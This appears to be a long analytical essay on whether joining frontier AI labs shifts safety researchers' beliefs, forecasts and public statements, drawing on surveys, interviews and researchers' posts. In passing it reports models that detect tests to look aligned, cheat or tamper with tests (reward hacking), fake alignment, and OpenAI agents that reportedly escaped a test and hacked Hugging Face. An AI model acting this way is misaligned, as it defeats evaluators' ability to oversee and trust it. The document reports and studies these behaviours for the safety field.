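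A result from Anthropic, a rival company, also influenced the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it could often detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler tool, which Turner had helped to popularise before he worked at any lab. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that researchers should choose a concrete task and try the simplest method first.

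Nanda's pessimism about full understanding dates from mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. That was well before the Sonnet experiment, so its result can't have started the change, though it may have strengthened it.

Outsiders can check most of his evidence by running probes and steering vectors on downloadable models. His job may still have affected what he considers useful. He told 80,000 Hours that a monitor must be cheap, because one that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it. Someone at Google will think about that more often than a professor will, and a professor who mainly wants to know how neural networks work has less reason to give up on an elegant explanation because it is expensive.

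One reader objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on roughly these grounds, arguing that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries by starting from their uses, and that Newton and Darwin would have done badly if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. The team replied that very powerful AI could arrive in two to five years, so research that becomes useful later may come too late. Plenty of people outside the labs share that judgement about the risk. The team also accepts that full understanding might still be possible, and describes it as one bet among several.

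Not all lab researchers share Nanda's preference for practical tools. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks and said that his field was making plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations. He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. These two cases show that lab researchers can hold either view, but two people are too few to show whether the companies favour different approaches.

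### Jan Leike took one plan to two employers

Leike worked at labs throughout the period of these statements, so his record can show only what happened when he changed employers. In July 2023 he was leading OpenAI's new Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. He explained its plan on Filan's podcast AXRP, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI gave the team four years to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and use it to work out how to align much more capable systems.

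The plan assumes that checking research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise an AI that worked much faster than they did. Leike told 80,000 Hours that year that he thought the plan was "pretty likely going to work".

Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024. His January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* still recommends an automated alignment researcher and argues that people need only align that system, which can then align superintelligence. The plan matches Anthropic's work, as it had matched OpenAI's, but Leike helped write OpenAI's plan and already held the idea when he joined Anthropic. His agreement with an employer is therefore poor evidence that the employer persuaded him, since the companies may have hired him because they liked the plan.

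His confidence in the plan has varied more than the plan itself. Early in 2025, about a year after he joined Anthropic, several companies' models were cheating on tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI puts another into tempting situations and a third judges how the second behaves. Anthropic's models improved on this measure between May and November 2025, and he wrote that OpenAI's and Google's had improved at around the same time.

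Leike wrote that one type of misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there, while the DeepMind post by Nanda's team used the same model to warn that a score of zero can mislead. Leike acknowledged that models sometimes recognise tests, but his best guess was that this explained only a small part of the improvement, since a later model, Opus 4.5, was both less aware of tests and better behaved.

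Leike and his colleague Hubinger largely agree on the facts and the method, but Hubinger sounds less hopeful. Hubinger published his post two months before Leike's and thanked Leike, among others, for comments. He too called automating alignment research a very good plan. But he thought people still had to work on the hardest problems themselves, partly because the automated researcher must be trustworthy before anyone can rely on it, and partly because a race between companies might leave it too little time. Leike also called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem and said his team had made little progress on tasks whose results are hard to judge.

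A reader of Leike's post raised another objection to the method, arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and miss it when checking one another. Leike has mostly repeated the plan so far, but if he changes it in response, the dates of his statements will matter again.

### Researchers outside the labs turned to experiments too

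Turner and Hubinger moved from theory to experiments while much of the field was doing the same. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from early 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and criticised many of them for doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models.

By that November, most of the work that the nonprofit FAR.AI reported was experimental. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) describes weaknesses FAR.AI had found in Go programs that play better than any human, and new ways to test models both from the outside and by examining their internals. Interpretability also had many supporters outside the frontier labs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared list of the field's unsolved questions. Its authors included Nanda and several Anthropic researchers,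 but most were at universities, nonprofits and smaller companies.

Some researchers outside the labs have become as hopeful about current methods as anyone inside them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood and FAR.AI, went much further and quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Neither Leike nor Hubinger has been so dismissive of the remaining problems. If Garriga-Alonso had joined Anthropic the year before, many people would probably have attributed his views to working there.

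Even MIRI, where Hubinger used to do theory, now draws on experiments. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) is about models that find unintended ways to score well, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. It cites several experimental benchmarks and an Anthropic report on real incidents. MIRI's report suggests that Hubinger would have found experimental evidence hard to ignore if he had stayed, but it doesn't show that he would have built model organisms, because citing experiments is easier than running them.

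The most likely common cause is that models became worth experimenting on. In 2019, researchers interested in deceptive AI had no examples to study. By 2025, models sometimes recognised tests, cheated on coding tasks and pretended to share their trainers' aims, and anyone could download fairly capable ones. That would draw theorists towards experiments wherever they worked, and it explains much of the change in Turner's and Hubinger's work without assuming that their employers influenced them. It explains Nanda's change less well, because he was already running experiments and changed his mind about which ones to run.

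But the outsiders are not a clean comparison group, because the labs influence them too. Labs publish many of the results that outsiders follow up, and Anthropic helped make interpretability popular, if Dan Hendrycks is right. Nanda alone has trained about 50 people through MATS. Some of them presumably work outside the labs and prefer the methods he taught them, so subtracting their change from his would understate the effect of joining a lab.

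## How much of the change is shared by the whole field?

Forecasts, like methods, have shifted across the field. Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, many people who had never worked at a frontier lab came to expect AI to matter more and to arrive sooner. If Ruth, the imaginary researcher, changed her forecasts in the same way after joining a lab, she might well have done so if she had stayed at her university. Repeated surveys give some idea of how much people's views change without a new job, but they have tracked views about the pace of AI far better than views about its dangers.

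### The same question nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists as panel members. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

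The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two rounds of forecasts from the same 264 experts and superforecasters, and also reports the public's answers. In the first round, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. Panellists gave a probability to each level of a scale that ranks technologies by their impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. These probabilities yield an expected level for each person.

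| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individuals changed much more than these averages suggest. Over nine months, 15% of the 264 panel members raised their forecasts by more than a whole level (the distance between credit cards and electricity), and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Changes that large are common among people whose jobs presumably stayed the same, so similar changes in three of Ruth's colleagues at the lab would be weak evidence that the lab caused them.

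The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended almost exactly where the experts had started, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. If the superforecasters had been treated as new lab employees and the experts as the comparison group, a difference-in-differences analysis would have wrongly attributed a rise of 0.19 to joining a lab, nearly as large as the experts' whole shift. Groups that start at different levels can converge for reasons unrelated to employment, so joiners should be compared with people who held similar views beforehand.

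About two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the panel appear in the comparison, and those who dropped out may have changed differently. Still, following the same people is a big advantage over surveying a different group each time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so at least 2,040 people in the later survey had not answered the earlier one. The average answer could differ between the two surveys because different people replied, even if nobody had changed their mind.

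The LEAP question is also of limited use for comparison with researchers who join labs. It covers how much AI will change society but not whether the change will be good, so an AI that cured every disease could score as highly as one that killed everybody. The second round closed on 11 May 2026, so its results don't reflect anything that happened that autumn.

### Evidence that reached everyone

People outside the labs had good reasons to revise their forecasts based on public information. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts how well the best AI model would do on a set of very hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this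 meant five problems out of 15, and that the four best earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was less dramatic than it looked. The result still came about five years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

The most abrupt revision came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the labs whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, had been publishing regular revisions and responded within days.

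The AI Futures Project's earlier revisions that year had been smaller. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group uses the term for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

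The November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is about a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029, and the others had expected it later. By November, all of them thought it would probably be reached in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the largest influence on their forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as they inferred from the report.

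None of these forecasters had just taken a job at a lab. If a researcher joined Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and cut two years off her timeline by the end of November, she would have moved about as far as they did. However, other outsiders moved less or not at all. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many people's responses to the METR report, including those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and a good number of sceptics. If the researcher were compared with the sceptics instead, her change would look like an effect of her job.

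METR was describing work inside Anthropic, so some of the company's staff had presumably noticed the acceleration before outsiders read about it. Suppose Ruth sees it in July and shortens her timeline at once, while her old colleagues shorten theirs in November. A study that ended in September would show a large gap between them, which might be gone by December. Her job would have caused that gap, but only by giving her the news four months early. A study of joiners should therefore continue until well after important inside evidence becomes public.

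### Expecting AI sooner and expecting it to be worse

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. It differs from a risk estimate, but changing one can change the other. LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 shows how. It asked panellists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers.

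| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose Ruth accepts the figures for 2050 and, to keep the sum simple, considers only these two kinds of world. Her overall risk estimate is

(chance of rapid progress × 5%) + (chance of slow progress × 1%)

If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her estimate is 1.8%. If the METR report leads her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate nearly doubles to 3.4%, though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous rapid or slower progress would be.

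Suppose Ruth has also joined a lab, where the safety work impresses her and she lowers her estimate of the risk under rapid progress from 5% to 2%. Her overall estimate would then be 1.6%, close to her original 1.8%. Readers who saw only the published figure would miss two large changes of mind, one shared with the field and another that might come from her job. Asking researchers for separate estimates under slow and rapid progress would reveal both.

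Beliefs about timing and danger are only loosely connected across people. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, who included many leaders of AI safety organisations. Those who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

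The repeated surveys mostly cover timing and impact. LEAP's catastrophe figures come from a single round, so they can't show change. The evidence is therefore fairly good that outsiders' timelines shortened during 2026, but much weaker on whether outsiders also became more worried about catastrophe. If a joiner's p(doom) fell from 30% to 20% over that year, nobody could yet say with confidence how much of the fall, if any, reflected a change across the whole field.

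In 2017, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value because technical safety problems remained unsolved. The commenter on Carlsmith's draft report was apparently referring to this figure. When Bensinger surveyed the field with a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of those organisations as their affiliation (about 58%) gave more than 10%. He thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but that his original claim may also have been wrong. Nobody ran the survey in 2017, so there is no way to tell whether the researchers' views had changed.

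### Employers in 2021

That survey also shows the most striking difference between employers. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied. They worked mainly at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, or had recently left OpenAI. The second question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

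| Group | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | about 21% | 26% |
| No employer given | about 45% | 35% |
| All named employers except MIRI | about 28% | 26% |

The gap of almost 60 points between MIRI and OpenAI is much too large for one odd answer to explain, even though only five people said they worked at MIRI. OpenAI's mean is only 7 points below the average for all the named employers apart from MIRI, and with so few people, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The gap between MIRI and OpenAI is therefore mostly due to MIRI being the unusual employer.

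Seventeen of the 44 respondents did not name their employer, and nobody named DeepMind. DeepMind researchers may have left that question blank or not replied at all. People who worry that their estimate will embarrass their employer have a reason to do either.

Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. A forum contributor attributed an estimate of 80% to him, which is the same as the MIRI mean. If he did say 80%, his estimate was typical of MIRI but would have stood out at OpenAI. To find out whether Anthropic changed his views, we would need to compare him with people who stayed at MIRI. Compared with the whole field, he might look alarmed even if his estimate had fallen a long way.

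### Two surveys, two averages

Around the same time, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 people in the field about existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean estimate was 23% and the median 10%, compared with about 40% and 30% for Bensinger's second question. Other things being equal, their figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, so this is surprising. Their question included deliberate misuse of AI and failures of governance, while Bensinger's covered only AI systems that do not do what their deployers want.

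The wording may still have shifted answers in the opposite direction. "Existential catastrophe" sounds more extreme than a future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, even if specialists intend them to mean roughly the same. Some respondents may also have read "catastrophe" as extinction, even though it was defined differently. Interpretation can change an answer considerably. One person commenting on Bensinger's survey answered 50% to the second question, then explained that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

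The answer formats differed too. Bensinger asked people to write in a probability. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. This list could make very low answers seem normal, and it also puts them first. Bensinger suspected that the imbalance between low and high options mattered more than their order.

The two surveys also differed in who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Removing those five lowers the mean in Bensinger's survey from about 40% to about 35%, which closes 5 of the 17 points between the two means. The other survey also went to many more small organisations, and it left out OpenAI and DeepMind. Bensinger asked for people who researched long-term AI topics, whereas the other team wanted people who had taken time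 to form their own views on existential risk. Finally, some respondents knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, which may have made them more willing to give a high figure.

Nobody can divide the remaining 12 points among these causes, because the surveys differed in all of these ways at once. The two surveys covered overlapping groups at about the same time, yet their medians were 20 points apart. If a researcher had answered one before joining a lab and the other afterwards, the change of questionnaire alone might have looked like a large effect of the job.

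Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither was designed to cover Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, the year of the surveys. They are evidence that staff at different employers once held very different views, but they are unsuitable as a baseline for people who joined labs in 2025.

### Employers in 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have found much smaller differences, but they asked different questions of broader groups. LEAP's first three rounds compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons on questions about AI progress, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. *Introducing LEAP* concludes that the groups largely predict similar futures.

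Frontier labs could still affect their staff's forecasts. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at one of five leading AI companies, and the five included the chipmaker Nvidia. If those 20 people gave estimates 10 points higher than everyone else's, the average for the whole industry group would rise by only 2.6 points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a panel of this size.

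Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also surveyed AI company employees as a separate group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. The main results combine the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts", and the middle half of these experts put the probability of slow AI progress between about 17% and 60%. If colleagues disagree this much, you can't infer much about someone's views from where they work.

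The groups disagreed more about a world in which AI advances rapidly. In that world, the median AI expert expected the American economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%. The AI experts might have learned something about the technology that economists had not, or economists might know more about why growth is hard to raise. The forecasts concern growth and jobs, and the 27 industry employees were research and engineering staff at companies that develop or apply frontier models, not a sample of safety researchers. The survey took around eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts the team contacted finished it, so those who did may be unusual.

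Interviews have found a clearer divide between lab researchers and academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI would soon automate AI research, which might let each generation of systems build a better one. Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to this through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and the former lab researchers were split.

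Even so, 20 of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the group disagreed mainly about whether and how quickly it would happen. METR's later report on Anthropic suggests that the lab researchers were closer to right, at least about speed.

The sample was small and far from random. The team invited 182 people and found ten of its participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted participants into the categories used in the published charts. These limitations don't make the divide implausible, but they do make any estimate of its size unreliable.

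The most recent risk estimates from people who work on AI safety come from the February 2026 summit survey of 59 attendees. They put the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

Critics objected to calling this the view of the field's leaders. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas that he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. He added that attendees could read influential essays by prominent members of the same circle before answering. An organiser accepted that the event favoured people focused on existential risk, but thought the essays had less influence because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another critic cared more about whether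 the organisers had invited the sharpest opponents of the consensus, such as people who campaign for a pause in AI development. A third pointed out that people who aren't worried about AI rarely become AI safety leaders.

The criticism is mostly about whose views the average represents, so it also applies to the choice of a comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. These figures describe different events and dates, but the gap is too large for that to explain easily. A researcher with views like the typical LEAP expert's would become much more worried if she moved towards Amodei's opinion, while somebody from MIRI with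 an estimate of 80% would become much less worried. A study that averaged the two might find no change.

### What a gap on one date cannot show

If a survey today found that lab researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, and researchers at nonprofits put it at 50%, those averages could have arisen in many ways.

| What happened | Lab researchers | Nonprofit researchers | Extra change at the lab |
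|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed their mind | 20% → 20% | 50% → 50% | 0 points |
| Lab researchers became less worried | 50% → 20% | 50% → 50% | −30 points |
| Lab researchers became more worried | 10% → 20% | 50% → 50% | +10 points |
| Everybody became less worried | 40% → 20% | 70% → 50% | 0 points |

The survey would give the same result in all four cases. In the third, joining a lab may have made people more worried, although they are still less worried than anyone outside the labs. Telling the cases apart would require earlier answers from the same people, and even then the joiners might have changed without joining.

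The interviews suggest several ways a gap could arise. Lab participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in rapid progress often leave universities for labs, so the two groups would differ even before anyone started work at a lab. They also said they had seen confident predictions of AI's limits fail one after another, which could persuade people that progress is rapid after they joined. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

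Universities also shape opinions, so a comparison group outside the labs shows what people say under different pressures rather than under no pressure. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues might deride anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If a researcher kept quiet about that possibility at her university but discusses it freely at a lab, the university may have distorted her public statements more than the lab does now.

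Sampling error makes small gaps between groups hard to interpret. The risk estimates in the summit survey had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the answers of ten lab researchers and ten nonprofit researchers varied that much, the standard error of the gap between their average estimates would be 24 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 11 points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of more than about 21 points. The 60-point gap between MIRI and OpenAI was far larger than that, but chance could explain a 10-point gap between a lab and a typical nonprofit.

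LEAP could eventually do better than any of these snapshots. The institute plans to run it until 2028 and repeat many of its questions, and some panellists will probably change employers in that time. If one joined a frontier lab, the institute would already have her earlier answers, and answers to the same questions from hundreds of people who stayed where they were. Few panellists are safety researchers, so collecting even ten such cases might take years unless the institute recruited more people from the nonprofits and training programmes where labs usually find such researchers.

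## Does a lab job change what researchers say in public?

Podcasts and posts record what someone was willing to say to a particular audience, unlike surveys such as LEAP, which are meant to record what people believe. A lab job can change what a researcher is willing to say even if her beliefs stay the same. Several lab researchers have described this pressure, though they disagree about how strong it is and whether they should resist it.

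### Why someone might say less than she believes

Suppose Ruth still puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% after a year at her lab, and a podcast host asks her about it. Her estimate may rest partly on a test result she has promised to keep confidential. She could give the number alone, but it would sound arbitrary, so she may prefer to talk about something else.

A lab researcher may also need permission to appear on a podcast at all. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in an online discussion in 2025 that companies' communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. The host usually wants to interview other people from the same lab, which gives the host a reason to agree. Listeners wouldn't know about any cuts.

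Colleagues also influence what researchers say in public. A critic of the labs condensed several private conversations into one anonymised dialogue, in which a friend at a lab won't publicly support an international agreement to stop the AI race because he would lose face with his colleagues. The critic wanted such friends to speak out, so the dialogue is weak evidence of how common the worry is. But it is easy to believe that people avoid calling their colleagues' work reckless. Ruth may also hope to persuade her managers to delay a dangerous release, and fear losing their trust if her comments lead to an awkward headline.

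Journalists add to the pressure when they don't separate a researcher's personal views from the company's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks began his September 2026 thread about extinction by saying he was posting in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger posted from his own account about development becoming too fast to keep safe, but Mills, quoting the post, identified him only as Anthropic's alignment lead. If Ruth expects reporters to quote her by job title, she may choose her words as if she were speaking for the company.

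### Should researchers who want a halt say so?

The 2025 discussion began with a call for lab researchers to say so publicly if they would prefer a ban on the most dangerous AI. Nate Soares of MIRI supported the call, and Nanda argued against it.

Soares sees a huge difference between saying that AI carries a lot of risk and asking the world to shut down every lab, including one's own. He reported that several elected officials had noticed that lab employees don't ask for such a shutdown. He suggested that researchers could say in a friendly tone, at the beginning or end of an interview, that they think the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, and spend the rest of the time on their research. Otherwise, he argued, listeners hear a lot of cheerful technical talk and conclude that the scientists have everything under control.

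Part of Nanda's answer was that he disagreed about policy. He doubted that governments would adopt a ban or carry it out well, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every current plan must fail. He asked critics to consider honest disagreement before concluding that a job had corrupted someone.

But he also described limits that would apply to a researcher who agreed with Soares. In his view, a large company lets employees talk to journalists as long as it trusts them not to produce damaging headlines, and anyone who breaks that trust will probably stop getting permission. He did not think one blunt remark would get a researcher fired. He could imagine a lab firing someone who kept saying inflammatory things on prominent podcasts after being told not to, but he wasn't certain it would.

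Nanda considers this normal corporate behaviour and worth putting up with, because media appearances are a small part of the good he thinks he can do at DeepMind. He worries that public criticism could lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. To change opinion inside a lab, he would rather circulate a memo or share alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular internal channels.

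Soares agreed that internal persuasion was probably better for researchers without a public profile, but he would not accept a ban on polite asides. He thought that a researcher who lost her lab's permission to speak because of such an aside should challenge the decision, and that leaving and saying why would be better than staying on those terms.

Nanda and Soares also disagreed about what speaking out would achieve. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees had joined such a call, and he doubted those employees would add much to warnings from famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Soares thought a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

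They hardly disagreed, however, about whether a lab job affects public speech. Nanda said audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company in the media is not fully speaking their mind. He regretted that people who watched his 80,000 Hours interview might draw some wrong conclusions from it.

### Richard Ngo's "vague miasma of fear"

Richard Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on AI safety and governance. When he resigned, he told colleagues that he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He said in the 2025 discussion that he used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares.

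Ngo recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly while he was at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. In hindsight, he often couldn't name anything concrete he should have been afraid of. For a while he was roughly indifferent about staying at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him.

He now thinks that very few people in an organisation act on their own view of what is dangerous to say, and that almost everyone avoids what they see others avoiding. If that is right, a taboo can survive without any manager having chosen it, and reading every contract and media policy would not reveal it.

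This is one person's memory, and he had left the company and changed his mind about the argument by the time he described it. An Anthropic employee working to make its models more capable gave a different account, calling humanity's approach to AI incredibly reckless. The employee thought a worldwide moratorium would be much better than the status quo, though a controlled slowdown would probably be better still. The employee also said that expressing such views inside Anthropic had few social consequences, but might well have more at other labs. A study that pooled all the labs could therefore miss a large effect at one of them.

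When researchers are reluctant to speak publicly, their views can also seem to change later than they did. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2025) reported. Someone relying only on his public statements would probably date the disagreement to the week he resigned.

### Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic

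Joe Carlsmith tried to settle the rules for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval only for writing that is specifically about his work there, such as designing Claude's character. On other subjects he must make clear that he speaks only for himself, and he planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he was going to write on AI.

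That is much more freedom than Nanda described, but the two cases are not quite comparable. Carlsmith's agreement covers writing, while Nanda was talking mainly about going on podcasts and speaking to journalists, and about a different company. Carlsmith was also in a good position to negotiate, because he had been publishing essays for years and could have found work elsewhere, whereas a new graduate might not think to ask for such an agreement.

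The agreement does not remove every pressure. Carlsmith expected to be busy, which could reduce his output even if no one objected to it. He also said he would not feel obliged to speak up every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with, so his silence about a decision would not mean he approved of it. If he could not write as much or as freely as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

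### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Ngo's fear was vague, but until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed.

After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back the equity. It also emailed former employees to release them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to the employee.

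The argument spread to other labs in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about their freedom to speak, six of them anonymously, as The Hill reported. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers the letter alongside Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his firing by OpenAI. The firing may have made other employees more cautious. That August, OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that "rigorous debate" about AI risks is crucial.

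It is unclear whether OpenAI released everyone from the agreement. One person in contact with about half a dozen former employees said that all of them were eventually released, and knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, apart from those with two-way agreements. Another person pointed out that several former policy staff had never reported being released, and that anyone still under the agreement couldn't say so.

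A former employee who promised not to criticise OpenAI could still put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but she might not be able to add that OpenAI's behaviour was one of her reasons. If she first criticised the company in June 2024, she may have held that opinion for years, or the dispute may have lowered her opinion of OpenAI.

### What employees say without their names

What people can say openly about AI risk can evidently change within weeks. In August 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among lab researchers. About a month later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote under his own name that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed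 for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. They were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some insiders wanted training to stop altogether. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

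By then, leaders of both companies had publicly called for limits on the pace of AI development, so an employee hardly needed anonymity to say that AI was moving too fast. The unnamed sources went further and made claims about particular models and their own bosses. Confidentiality rules could explain why they did not discuss unreleased models openly, but fear of the consequences better explains why they criticized executives anonymously.

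Mills spoke to more than two dozen people from companies with thousands of employees, and the most worried people have the most reason to talk to a reporter. There is also no record of what they thought before they were hired. A better test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, once for publication and once anonymously. If Ruth said 20% on a podcast and 30% in an anonymous survey that week, the ten-point difference would be an audience effect. If her public and anonymous answers had matched before she joined the lab, the job would be the most likely cause of the difference.

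### The same words on the same date

Open letters avoid some of these difficulties because all signatories endorse the same words at about the same time, so nobody has to decide whether one researcher's "serious risk" is larger than another's. People at frontier labs have signed three statements since 2023. The first is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* gives the wording of the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The figures for 2026 come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication.

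| Statement | What signatories endorsed | Signatories from the three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 12 of the first 50 names: OpenAI 5, Google DeepMind 5, Anthropic 2 |
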